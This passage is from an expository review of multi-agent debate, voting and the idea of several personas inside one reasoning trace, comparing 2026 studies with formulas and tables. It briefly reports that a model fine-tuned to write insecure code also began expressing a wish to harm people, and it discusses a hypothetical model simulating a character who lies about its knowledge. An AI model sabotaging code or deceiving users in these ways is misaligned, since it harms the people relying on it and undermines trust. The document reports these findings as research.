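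That figure is only an illustration. Kim and colleagues don't estimate the correlation, which would be hard to do because most perspectives never give a final answer. The formula does show why the number of perspectives doesn't reliably indicate how much they help. Researchers who want less correlated errors from one model can sample separate traces, as in self-consistency, so that no attempt depends on another's text. Those traces still share the model's parameters and lasting biases.

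### When the gain comes from searching or checking

The correlation formula applies to averages. Correlated attempts are much less of a problem in a search such as Countdown, where one success is enough.

Suppose each of five attempts has a 20% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Now suppose that 60% of the time all five attempts share the same fate, and that otherwise they are independent. This gives a correlation of 0.6, and the chance of at least one success is

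0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.39

Even with the same correlation that removed most of the benefit of averaging, a solver who makes several attempts is almost twice as likely to succeed as one who makes a single attempt.

Reading earlier attempts can even help a solver. If two of ten possible methods work, five people who each choose one at random, without consulting one another, have a 67% chance that at least one of them picks a working method. A single solver who remembers which methods failed and never repeats them has a 78% chance in five tries. Shared text makes estimates less independent, but it also lets a solver avoid repeating failed methods. A model may not use this advantage, as the reordered sums in the training trace from step 120 show.

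One person can also check their own work. A student who divides 408 by 17 and gets 23 can multiply back, find that 23 × 17 is 391, and correct the answer to 24. The check helps because it uses a different calculation, so a slip in the division is unlikely to recur in the multiplication. When a check depends on the same knowledge as the answer, their errors are correlated. A model that has wrong information about a chemical reaction may fail to catch its own mistake however many times it checks, and a second simulated voice with the same wrong information would miss it too.

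The experiments on repeated guesses therefore can't show how much a reasoning model gains on puzzles or proofs. They are better evidence about questions where the model has to estimate an answer and can't check it.

### Several characters, or one thinking aloud

If a trace contains several characters, they might at least differ in what they notice or believe. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic offer a theory that helps with this question, though they don't discuss the "societies of thought" study. They present the theory as a named version of an idea others had proposed.

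Marks and colleagues start from the premise that a model can't predict human writing well without modelling the people in it. To continue an argument on a web forum, for example, it needs to represent each participant's aims and style. During its first training, on a large body of text, the model therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines the one that answers users, which they call the Assistant. They compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story.

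Some of their evidence comes from surprising side effects of training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. A change of character would explain this in a way that a narrow coding habit wouldn't, because someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. The wider change didn't occur when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, which fits this explanation because writing such code on request is little evidence of a person's character.

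Researchers found further evidence inside a model that had become malicious in this way. One of its features was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and steering the model with that feature strengthened or weakened the bad behaviour.

In the simplest application of the theory, a reasoning trace is one character, the Assistant, thinking aloud. But Marks and colleagues also discuss the possibility that a model has a "router", a mechanism that chooses which persona to simulate. They imagine a model that can simulate two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If the model is trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could simulate Alice lying or switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. A model that switched personas like this between planning and checking would be writing several characters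 in one trace.

The theory leaves open which of these readings is right. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether models treat a chain of thought as the Assistant's own thinking or as a computation that helps them simulate what the Assistant does.

Contradictions in a model's output aren't enough to show that it is simulating two characters. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, denied it at the start of its answer, and then confirmed it again. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model had conflicting expectations of one character, that it is knowledgeable and that it tends to say no to simple arithmetic questions. They compare the model to an actor with inconsistent stage directions.

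Some details of the natural traces suggest a single character. The chemistry trace uses "I" throughout, with no sign that the word refers to someone else when the text moves from planning to checking. DeepSeek-R1's perspectives also vary little in conscientiousness. Kim and colleagues remark that most of them were "surprisingly disciplined and hard-working", as one would expect if Gemini had divided up the thoughts of one diligent assistant. Given the questionnaire's wording, though, the low variation is weak evidence.

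The fine-tuning dialogues, by contrast, each begin by defining their characters, such as an extrovert mathematician and an analytical engineer, and the model learns to write for all of them. The best evidence that dialogue helps therefore comes from text with several declared characters, but the claim about DeepSeek-R1 is about text that doesn't declare any.

Researchers could study natural traces by tracking personality traits in a model's activations. If the trace alternates between characters, a trait such as agreeableness should shift when Gemini marks a new perspective and return to its earlier level when the old one resumes, even if the reasoning from that perspective now serves a different purpose. If one character is thinking aloud, the trait should stay steady or vary with the task. Herrmann and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle this, because their directions represented stages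 of problem solving rather than personalities.

Herzog and Hertwig also had people forecast the 2007 Swiss parliamentary election twice, first from their own point of view and then from that of someone unlike themselves. Averaging the two forecasts improved accuracy by about as much as in the experiment with historical dates. Imagining another person's view gave the forecasters no new information, but it may have led them to use knowledge they had overlooked the first time.

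## Multi-agent debate and its results at equal computing cost

In a multi-agent debate, separate copies of a model each reach an answer before reading the others', unlike the perspectives in a single reasoning trace. Researchers have reported gains from this method since 2023, but a debate uses many times as much computing as a single answer. When researchers give simpler methods the same amount of computing, most of debate's advantage usually disappears.

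### How a debate runs

Du and colleagues' "society of minds" paper introduced the version of multi-agent debate that many later studies use. Each agent is one running copy of a language model with its own text.

1. Each agent answers the question without seeing the other answers.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, then keeps or changes its own answer.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
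4. If they still disagree at the end, the most common answer wins.

One of the paper's examples asks how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. Suppose three agents start like this:

| Agent | Working | First answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 175 + 140 + 280 | 595 |
| B | Doubles the diamonds instead of the rubies: 175 + 140 + 350 | 665 |
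| C | Leaves out the diamonds: 140 + 280 | 420 |

A vote at this point would end in a three-way tie. In the second round, B can compare its sum with A's, go back to the question and see that the emeralds depend on the rubies. C can notice the missing diamonds. If both correct themselves, all three agents answer 595. But if B and C had both doubled the diamonds, A would have faced two agents that agreed on 665, and might have given up the right answer.

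Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds of debate. On grade-school mathematics problems, debate raised the accuracy of the model behind ChatGPT at the time from 77% to 85%, while a vote among separate answers reached 81%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than current ones and the methods didn't have equal resources. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 test by Jie Huang and colleagues in which debate didn't beat voting on the same kind of problems when both methods used the same number of answers.

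### Variants

An older kind of debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, was meant to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue assigned, opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, and they don't need to agree. This design works best when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In Du and colleagues' procedure, every agent sees the same question, no agent has to defend a side, and the aim is a shared answer.

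Other researchers have varied the agents in the debate. Some give each agent a persona, such as a careful analyst or a sceptic. Others combine models from different companies, hoping that they will make different mistakes. Du and colleagues tried combining models on 20 mathematics problems. ChatGPT alone solved 14, Google's Bard alone solved 11, and the two together solved 17.

A mixture of agents is a related method that works in layers. Several copies of a model each propose an answer. In the next layer, each copy reads all the proposals and writes a new answer, and after the last layer a single copy combines the results. Each layer reads only the layer before it, so the text doesn't keep growing as it does in a debate, where agents keep the earlier exchanges.

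### What counts as the same budget

A debate among three agents over three rounds takes nine model calls. Comparing it with one call can't show whether the exchange helped, because nine answers are often better than one even if no agent reads another's.

Self-consistency is the natural control because it keeps the repeated answers and the vote but removes the exchange between agents. If a model answered yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and its errors were independent, a majority of nine answers would be right 73% of the time. Voting helps less in practice because samples from one model share its biases. If the model usually gives the same wrong answer to a question, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

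Matching the number of calls still leaves a difference, because agents in a debate have to read one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many separate samples would use the same number of tokens. Let K be the number of agents, T the number of rounds, c the length of the prompt and ℓ the length of an answer. The KT calls each use c + ℓ tokens. From the second round on, each agent also reads K − 1 answers, so the total is

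KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ

Dividing this by the cost of one sample, c + ℓ, gives

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ / (c + ℓ)

With three agents, three rounds, a 200-token prompt and 300-token answers, r is 0.6 and k is 16.2. The debate produces only nine answers but uses as many tokens as about 16 separate samples, so the fair comparison is a vote among that many samples. If every agent rereads all the answers from every earlier round, the number of samples rises to about 25.

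Tokens aren't a perfect measure either, because a model can read text faster than it can write it. No single comparison can match calls, tokens, time and money at once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore suggests a rule that depends on what researchers want to show. They must give the vote at least as much of the chosen resource as the debate to show that the debate does better, but they can give the vote less to show that it doesn't, because the vote then only has to do as well as the debate.

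### Debate against a vote

The broadest recent test found no advantage for debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 models from 11 developers, comparing a single answer, a debate among three agents over three rounds, and a vote among nine sampled answers. Each task had 100 problems, and the table gives average accuracy.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
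|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on every task except arithmetic, where the models had little room to improve. Against the vote, it tied on three tasks and lost on commonsense questions. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total, because the models also had to read each other's answers, and took 1.6 times as long. The vote did at least as well as debate with fewer resources, so by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule this is good evidence that the exchange gave these models no advantage.

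Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, and a long debate may reach that limit before the last round. The agents then return empty answers, which the scoring program marks wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.84 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 after the researchers gave the affected models room for more text. Any study that runs long debates among reasoning models without checking for empty answers could underrate debate in the same way.

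Wunderlich and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They estimated running time from the arithmetic a model performs and the data it moves through memory, and allowed each method up to about 20 times the estimated running time of one answer.

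| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture of agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Debate's 1.3-point lead is too small to rely on, since each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The mixture of agents' 2.7-point lead is more promising but still uncertain. Wunderlich and colleagues compared the best configuration of each method, and the multi-agent methods had more chances of a lucky result because they had two settings to vary, while self-consistency had only one. Wunderlich and colleagues answer that similar configurations showed the same pattern, as did some tests with another set of questions and a smaller model.

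They also found that model size can matter more than organisation. No method raised the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama above 53% on MMLU-Pro, even with more computing than the larger model used to score 64.3% with a single answer.

Both studies leave out the strongest current systems. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because leading models already solve most of these problems, which leaves little for debate to improve. Wunderlich and colleagues tested only models without special training in reasoning.

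### Debate against one longer attempt

A reasoning model can also use a larger budget by thinking for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares this with five multi-agent designs. The questions require connecting several facts, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. Each method had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes before its final answer, and agents in a team shared this limit.

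The table gives the average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions. In the sequential design, a planner divides the question into steps and each agent passes its result to the next.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
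| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, the models had too little room to reason usefully, and the teams did better than the single agent. From 500 tokens on, the single agent scored higher on average, though its lead over debate was under one point at the two largest budgets.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the test, was an exception to the average result on the harder set of questions. With this model, debate beat the ordinary single agent at every budget from 500 tokens up, scoring 47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. But Gemini models often stop thinking well before they reach their limit, so a team that calls the model several times may use more thinking tokens in total. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to consider different interpretations before answering, it reached 45.5%. Unequal thinking could therefore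 explain much of the difference, even though the official budgets were equal.

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Processing information can't add to what it reveals about Y, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal reader of C could always do at least as well as an ideal reader of M, since it could write the messages itself.

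This argument is correct, but it has limited use for real models. A model's written reasoning also comes entirely from the question and the model, so by the same argument it can't add information about the answer. It often helps anyway, because models aren't ideal readers and extra steps can make information easier to use. The inequality implies that agents with the same evidence can't create new evidence by talking, but it doesn't show which method makes better use of 5,000 tokens.

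Tran and Kiela tested what happens when a model has trouble using its context by damaging the text given to a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones or with blanks, the sequential team overtook the single agent. The single agent stayed ahead when the text contained irrelevant sentences instead. Dividing up the work may help when a model can't easily tell useful text from misleading text, but only severe damage reversed the result.

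In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) compared two other ways for models to spend a fixed budget on 216 programming problems: many separate attempts, or a single agent that could run and correct its code. The separate attempts solved more problems for the same money and for the same number of calls. The scoring favored separate attempts, because a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests.

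They derive a simple rule for cases like this, where success is easy to recognise. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the best method is the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

Suppose a quick attempt costs $1 and works 10% of the time, while a careful one costs $4 and works 30% of the time. The rule gives 0.105 for the quick attempt and 0.089 for the careful one, so the quick attempt is the better buy. For the same $4, four quick attempts have a 34% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁴). This assumes that attempts fail independently, which is optimistic for a model that doesn't know the necessary method.

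### Why the studies disagree

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared nine studies and found that they had held different things equal. The nine include the studies by Tran and Kiela and by Wunderlich and colleagues, as well as work by Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues, Prathyusha Jwalapuram and colleagues, and Yubin Kim and colleagues. (A different group, with Junsol Kim as first author, wrote the "societies of thought" study.) The table gives the average accuracy of the multi-agent systems minus that of the control, in percentage points.

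| Study | What the researchers held equal | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | Thinking tokens | −0.7 |
| Yubin Kim and colleagues | Limit on the number of steps | −4.2 |
| Choi and colleagues | Number of agents and number of votes | −3.1 |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues | Nothing, but they recorded the cost | −4.1 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Roughly, estimated running time | +2.0 |

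Debate can appear to help or hurt accuracy depending on what it is compared with. In Choi and colleagues' study, debate was right 71.5% of the time, 4.5 points more than a single answer (67.0%). But a vote among the five agents' first answers, given before they had read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time. Repeated sampling had added about 7.6 points, and the debate that followed lost about 3 of them. The vote used only the first step of the debate, so it must have taken less computation, and extra computation can't explain its higher accuracy.

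Across the nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 cases in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the researchers had also tested a vote. In 53 of those cases, the multi-agent system did not beat the vote. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower than votes or controls on an equal budget.

That average is not a reliable estimate of the general effect of debate. Six of the nine studies were sceptical tests of claims about multi-agent systems, and one of them supplied more than a third of the results. The average also mixes debates with very different designs. Tran and Kiela's average changes from −0.7 to +0.2 if we leave out their sequential teams, which work much like one long attempt. The audit is more useful for explaining individual disagreements than for estimating how often teams help.

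The benefits of collaboration also depend on the type of task. Yubin Kim and colleagues studied agents that use tools, such as a program for editing code, and found that these benefits fade once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. A stronger agent leaves fewer errors for others to correct, but coordination still uses computation.

Results can differ even on the same test. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that a mixture of agents scored 7.2 points below a vote that used as many tokens on MMLU-Pro, whereas Wunderlich and colleagues had found it 2.7 points above. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two layers, while Wunderlich and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model and four layers. They also measured computing use differently, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time to see which matters.

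### Repairing errors and abandoning right answers

Debate does correct mistakes. In Ferreira and colleagues' transcripts, agents changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Most corrections came from the first exchange. In teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed level through five rounds. Some teams overturned a wrong majority.

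Whether these changes help depends on how good the agents are at the start. Let p be the share of agents with the right answer, a the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in the next round, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the share then changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

The change is positive only if p is below

p* = a / (a + b)

If each wrong agent has a 30% chance of switching to the right answer in a round (a) and each right agent has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one (b), debate lowers average accuracy when it starts above a threshold of 75%. A team that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, but a team that starts at 85% falls to 81%. The better team loses accuracy because more of its agents have a right answer to lose, even though each wrong agent is three times as likely to switch. The formula treats a and b as fixed, although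 agents are probably more likely to change when most others disagree with them. It also gives the average agent's accuracy, not the accuracy of the final vote.

The vote can get worse even when the average agent improves, because agents that copy one another tend to make the same errors. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "blind conformity", in which agents in the minority drop their own reasoning to match the majority. Du and colleagues had already noticed that a debate could end in confident agreement on a wrong answer. They also found their agents rather agreeable, perhaps because of how developers train models to respond to people.

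Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with separate answers on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. After debating, five copies of the small Llama model all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions. Five separate answers all agreed on a wrong answer for 2.4%, so debate produced unanimous wrong answers almost seven times as often. This matters even if accuracy is the same, because people may take agreement as a sign that an answer is reliable.

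Wu and colleagues argue that having agents state how confident they are and pass on only the confident answers can make conformity worse, because models are often highly confident in wrong answers. Filtering by how predictable the text is to the model has a similar problem, since an incorrect argument can be fluent. Wu and colleagues instead trained a separate program to choose which answers each agent reads in each round, based on how far the agents agree. They report better accuracy than earlier debate methods with fewer tokens. A simpler way to limit conformity is to stop after the first exchange, since later rounds seem to correct few errors.

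#### Whether the other agents' answers matter

An agent may correct its answer during a debate just because it gets a second chance, whatever the other agents wrote. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this by replacing the other agents' answers. In one condition, each agent saw its own earlier answer presented as another agent's. In another, it saw answers to unrelated questions.

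A second attempt alone improved accuracy by up to 18 points, while debate differed from self-correction by at most 3 points. On mathematics problems with open answers, even the unrelated text worked about as well as self-correction. For teams of identical small models, most of the gain therefore seems to come from trying again rather than from the other agents' contributions.

By contrast, Wunderlich and colleagues found that their larger model did worse when it criticised and revised its own answer than when it answered once. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the prompts, models and tasks all differed, but they show that reviewing an answer doesn't always help.

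#### When agents have different evidence

Agents can give one another new evidence only if they start with different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a version of the hidden profile, a task that human groups often fail because they don't pool what they know. Five agents chose among four candidates. All five had the same four facts, which favoured the wrong candidate, and each also had two private facts that favoured the right one.

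| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One copy with all the facts | 92.5% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Debate in which messages came from other problems | 24.8% |
| Debate among agents with different facts | 18.2% |
| Vote among agents with different facts | 7.7% |

Debate did better than voting but still worse than guessing. In 94% of the problems, at least one agent failed to mention all of its private facts. An agent that had chosen the wrong candidate changed its answer only 4.4% of the time when all four others had chosen the wrong candidate too, compared with 63% when the messages came from other problems.

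The simplest solution was to give one copy of the model all the facts. This isn't always possible, for example when there is too much text for one model to read or when privacy rules keep the data apart. Debate has a clearer purpose in those cases, but this small model shared evidence too poorly to benefit much. A stronger model might benefit more.

### Falling returns to team size

Conformity also limits what larger teams can add. Bertalanič and Fortuna named their paper after Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling together on a rope each pull less hard as the group grows. They measure a team by how many independent agents it is worth:

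N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers. This is another form of the formula for one person's repeated guesses. If ρ is 0.5, then 30 agents are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of agents can be equivalent to more than 2.

Discussion raises ρ. Suppose each agent reads k others per round and has a chance q of adopting the majority's answer from each member of the majority it reads. Bertalanič and Fortuna estimate that after τ rounds of revision

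ρ = 1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − q)^(kτ)

where ρ₀ is the correlation before any discussion. If ρ₀ is 0.5 and q is 0.1, reading four agents in each of two rounds raises ρ to about 0.78. Reading two agents in each of four rounds has the same effect, because only the product of k and τ matters. Cutting the number of connections between agents and then adding rounds therefore wouldn't preserve their independence. The estimate applies best when agents already mostly agree.

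In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 30 agents debating open-ended mathematics problems produced about as much variety in their answers as 1.8 independent agents would. Without influence from other agents, the equivalent number was about 6. On difficult multiple-choice questions, it was only about 1.2 for 30 debaters, mainly because the copies of the model nearly always agreed before they read each other's answers.

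These figures measure variety, which isn't always desirable. If 30 agents discuss a problem and all reach the right answer, they also count as one. More worrying, individual agents improved by about 8 points on the mathematics problems, but their teams did no better than teams whose members never read one another's answers. The agents' improvements overlapped, so the final vote gained little from them.

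Wunderlich and colleagues saw the same limit in accuracy, which rose as debates grew to four agents and then fell. Extra rounds made no clear difference to accuracy with larger teams and lowered it with only two agents.

### Personas and mixed models

Personas are an easy way to make identical agents differ, but they didn't help in Ferreira and colleagues' tests. The researchers wrote 50 unusual personas, including a "Zen master communicating in koans", and for each model chose the three furthest apart in that model's internal representations. These teams did worse than teams without personas, scoring 73.9% compared with 78.3% on commonsense questions.

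Teams with three nearly identical personas did worst, losing 7.3 points on the same task. Accuracy stayed level or rose slightly as the personas became more varied, so too much diversity wasn't the cause. Ferreira and colleagues call the loss a "persona tax" on small models and conclude that playing any part takes capacity the models need for the problem. The loss was smaller in stronger models, and on two tasks the largest model they tested did better with personas than with a vote, so the result may not apply to leading systems.

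The case for combining different models is stronger, because models with different training may make different mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing models was the only change they tested that raised the limit on a team's effective size. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models.

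Even so, the advantage of a mixed team seems to come from having different models, and a vote can capture it without any debate. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote among nine answers from the same models. Voting scored about one point higher on average, 89.4% to 88.4%. On some knowledge tasks, weak and medium models together beat the best member's solo score by more than 10 points, but voting produced this benefit more often than debate did. With four-model teams, debate and voting scored about the same.

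Combining models that make different mistakes doesn't guarantee a better result. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined a Llama model with a Qwen model, the correlation between correct answers fell noticeably, but the accuracy of the vote rose by only 0.3 points. A weaker model can add wrong answers along with variety. In Ferreira and colleagues' teams, accuracy closely followed the strength of the members, rising from 75.6% for three weak models to 93.7% for three strong ones.

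### When many agents beat one stronger agent

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, offer a mathematical model of the choice between many cheap agents and one expensive one. They consider questions with two possible answers and describe an agent by its bias, μ. An agent with bias μ is right with probability (1 + μ)/2, so a bias of 0 is guessing and a bias of 1 is perfect. More computing makes an agent better. If it receives an amount x, its bias is roughly

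μ = c·x^β

where c is a constant. The exponent β shows how much a single agent gains from extra computing. If β is 0.3, doubling x raises the bias by about 23%.

Liu and colleagues arrange the agents in a tree because a model can read only a limited amount of text, too little to take in messages from thousands of agents. Each agent at the bottom works alone. Above them, small groups vote, and the results go through further layers of votes until there is one final answer.

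For groups of three, a majority vote among independent agents multiplies a small bias by 1.5. If the three share the same success or failure with probability ρ, the vote adds nothing in those cases. Messages can also lose information, so that only a fraction γ of the bias survives. Treating these two effects as separate, each layer multiplies the bias by

α = γ[ρ + 1.5(1 − ρ)]

If α is below 1, every layer makes the answer worse and a large tree ends up close to guessing. With ρ = 0.6 and γ = 0.8, for instance, α is 0.96. If α is above 1, the bias grows with each layer. A tree with L layers has N = 3^L agents at the bottom, so their combined bias grows by

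α^L = N^s, where s = ln α / ln 3

Now suppose a fixed budget B is divided equally among the N agents, and that the messages cost nothing. Each agent receives B/N, and the final bias is

c(B/N)^β · N^s = c·B^β · N^(s − β)

This increases with N only if s is greater than β. Many agents therefore beat one stronger agent when organisation improves their answer faster than extra computing improves a single agent's answer.

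With independent agents and perfect messages, s is about 0.37. If β is 0.3, dividing the budget among many agents is better. With a correlation of 0.4 and messages that keep 90% of the bias, s falls to about 0.14, and one strong agent is better. Copies of the same model can easily have a correlation this high, which may explain why larger teams often perform worse than expected.

The condition holds only while the bias is small. Once a team is nearly always right, or has reached the limit set by its shared errors, adding agents can't keep multiplying the bias. Liu and colleagues tested their predictions in simulations based on the same assumptions and compared the general pattern with Yubin Kim and colleagues' results. They didn't run new experiments with language models.

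The model's agents also send only votes or scores, so one agent can't point out another's mistake, such as forgetting to count the diamonds. The model therefore leaves out the main reason to prefer debate to voting. To include it, researchers would need to measure how often reading an argument corrects an error that another independent attempt would have missed, and subtract how often it spreads one.

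## One model's internal debate compared with separate agents

Kim and colleagues didn't compare a reasoning model with a team of agents. In the training dialogues they call "multi-agent", one Qwen model wrote every character's part, and each small model trained on them learned to write all the parts too. The study gives some support to teaching one model a conversational form, but it doesn't show whether that model would do better or worse than a team.

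A direct test could use the same dialogues to compare one small model that writes every character with several copies that each write one character, under the same token limit.

Even without such a test, Kim and colleagues recommend that developers explore more complex structures than simple debate and fill them with varied personalities and expertise. In VentureBeat's *AI models that simulate internal debate dramatically improve accuracy*, Evans adds that a debate needs "different views and dispositions that make debate inevitable". The article applies this idea to prompts, for example by giving one character the outlook of a risk-averse compliance officer. Kim and colleagues steered and trained models, but they didn't test whether asking a model to argue with itself improves its answers. Small models did worse with assigned personas in Ferreira and colleagues' debates, so developers should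 test such prompts before relying on them.

### How the two arrangements differ

| | One model's trace | A team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | Each perspective can draw on all the earlier text | Each agent answers before reading the others |
| Information and tools | One set | Can differ between agents |
| Underlying models | One | One or several |
| Working text | All in one place | Divided among agents, who exchange messages |
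| Cost | One pass | Several passes, plus reading the messages |
| What shapes the exchange | Training that rewards right answers | Usually only a prompt |

Separate agents have the advantage of **independent first answers**. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compares a group of debaters with one model given the same number of tokens for a single long chain of thought. With Falcon3-7B, the group led by 9.9 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and 8.9 on MMLU-Pro. With Qwen2.5-7B, it led by 4.9 and 0.2 points. The single chains stopped improving after roughly 270 to 540 tokens, so the remaining tokens didn't help. But voting among separate answers gave the same advantage without any messages between agents, which suggests that the benefit came from making several attempts. Both models are small and lack the training that helps DeepSeek-R1 use a long chain of thought.

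**Different information and tools** favour the team in principle, but the evidence is thin. The small agents in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's hidden-profile test did worse than guessing when they had to pool private facts. Tran and Kiela left tools out of their study, so their results in favour of single agents don't cover a team in which one agent searches the web while another runs code. A single agent can also use both tools, but it has to keep all the results in one text.

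A team whose agents use **different underlying models** also has an advantage, since one model can't supply another's knowledge. But Ferreira and colleagues found that a vote among different models can capture this benefit without a debate.

**Shared working text** usually gives the single model an advantage. Tran and Kiela compared one Gemini 2.5 Flash agent with a sequential team on 1,175 questions that each required four linked facts. Both were right on 265 questions, only the single agent on 124, and only the team on 72. When only the single agent succeeded, the right answer appeared in its thinking 42.7% of the time, compared with 18.6% for the team. The team had often drifted from the question in these cases. When only the team succeeded, it had considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent.

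Dividing the text therefore widened the search but made it easier to lose track of the question. Choosing the right answer whenever either system had it would give a score of 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. Running the single agent twice might produce some of the same gain, so the difference doesn't show that a team is necessary.

A single model **costs less** to run than separate agents. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tests a single agent told to work carefully, try several approaches and verify its answer. The table compares this agent with a debate on a set of hard multiple-choice questions.

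| Model | One ordinary answer | One careful answer | Tokens | Debate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.3% | 66.7% | 619 | 60.7% | 17,401 |
| Ministral | 53.7% | 70.0% | 1,536 | 62.0% | 28,631 |
| Llama | 46.0% | 46.7% | 1,408 | 45.0% | 18,723 |

With all three models, the careful agent did better than the debate and used 13 to 28 times fewer tokens. It did worse on hard arithmetic problems, where Qwen scored 43.5% with the careful prompt and 58.8% in a debate. But Qwen scored 61.0% when it revised its answers without reading other agents' answers, using less than a third of the debate's tokens.

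Training currently favours the single model. Reinforcement learning can teach a reasoning model when a second look is useful, whereas most debating agents learned to solve problems alone and debate only because they are prompted to. Developers can change this by training models for debate.

### Whether internal debate makes external debate redundant

A developer might conclude from the study that a reasoning model no longer needs other agents to argue with. Kim and colleagues don't say this, but one could argue for it as follows:

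1. Debate helps because agents make competing attempts and correct one another's errors.
2. A reasoning model has learned to do both within one trace.
3. The other agents have no knowledge, information or tools that the model lacks.
4. One trace uses a given number of tokens at least as well as a team would.
5. Adding other agents to a reasoning model therefore gains nothing.

The account of why debate helps is only partly right, because much of the improvement over a single answer comes from voting among independent attempts. The attempts within one model's reasoning trace aren't independent, so internal debate could replace the discussion between agents but not their independence.

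Reasoning models sometimes abandon right answers, so it is also uncertain how well they have learned to correct themselves. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) offers some evidence that training a single agent isn't enough. It trains a moderator to decide when to stop a debate and which answer wins. A single agent with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained by the same reinforcement learning method on the same sources of problems, did worse than the moderated debate. However, the single agent was rewarded only for its final answers, and a debate uses more tokens per question.

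Another agent brings something new if it has a private document, a different tool or different training, but not if it is an identical copy that reads the same text. The same condition limits Tran and Kiela's theoretical argument for single agents, which assumes that every message in the team comes from text the single agent can also read. The argument no longer applies if an agent looks something up, because its message can then contain information that wasn't in that text.

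The model and the task determine whether one trace uses tokens better than separate agents. In Tran and Kiela's tests, single agents with 500 or more thinking tokens did at least as well on average as multiple agents, but the small models in *Think More or Read More?* soon stopped benefiting from a longer chain.

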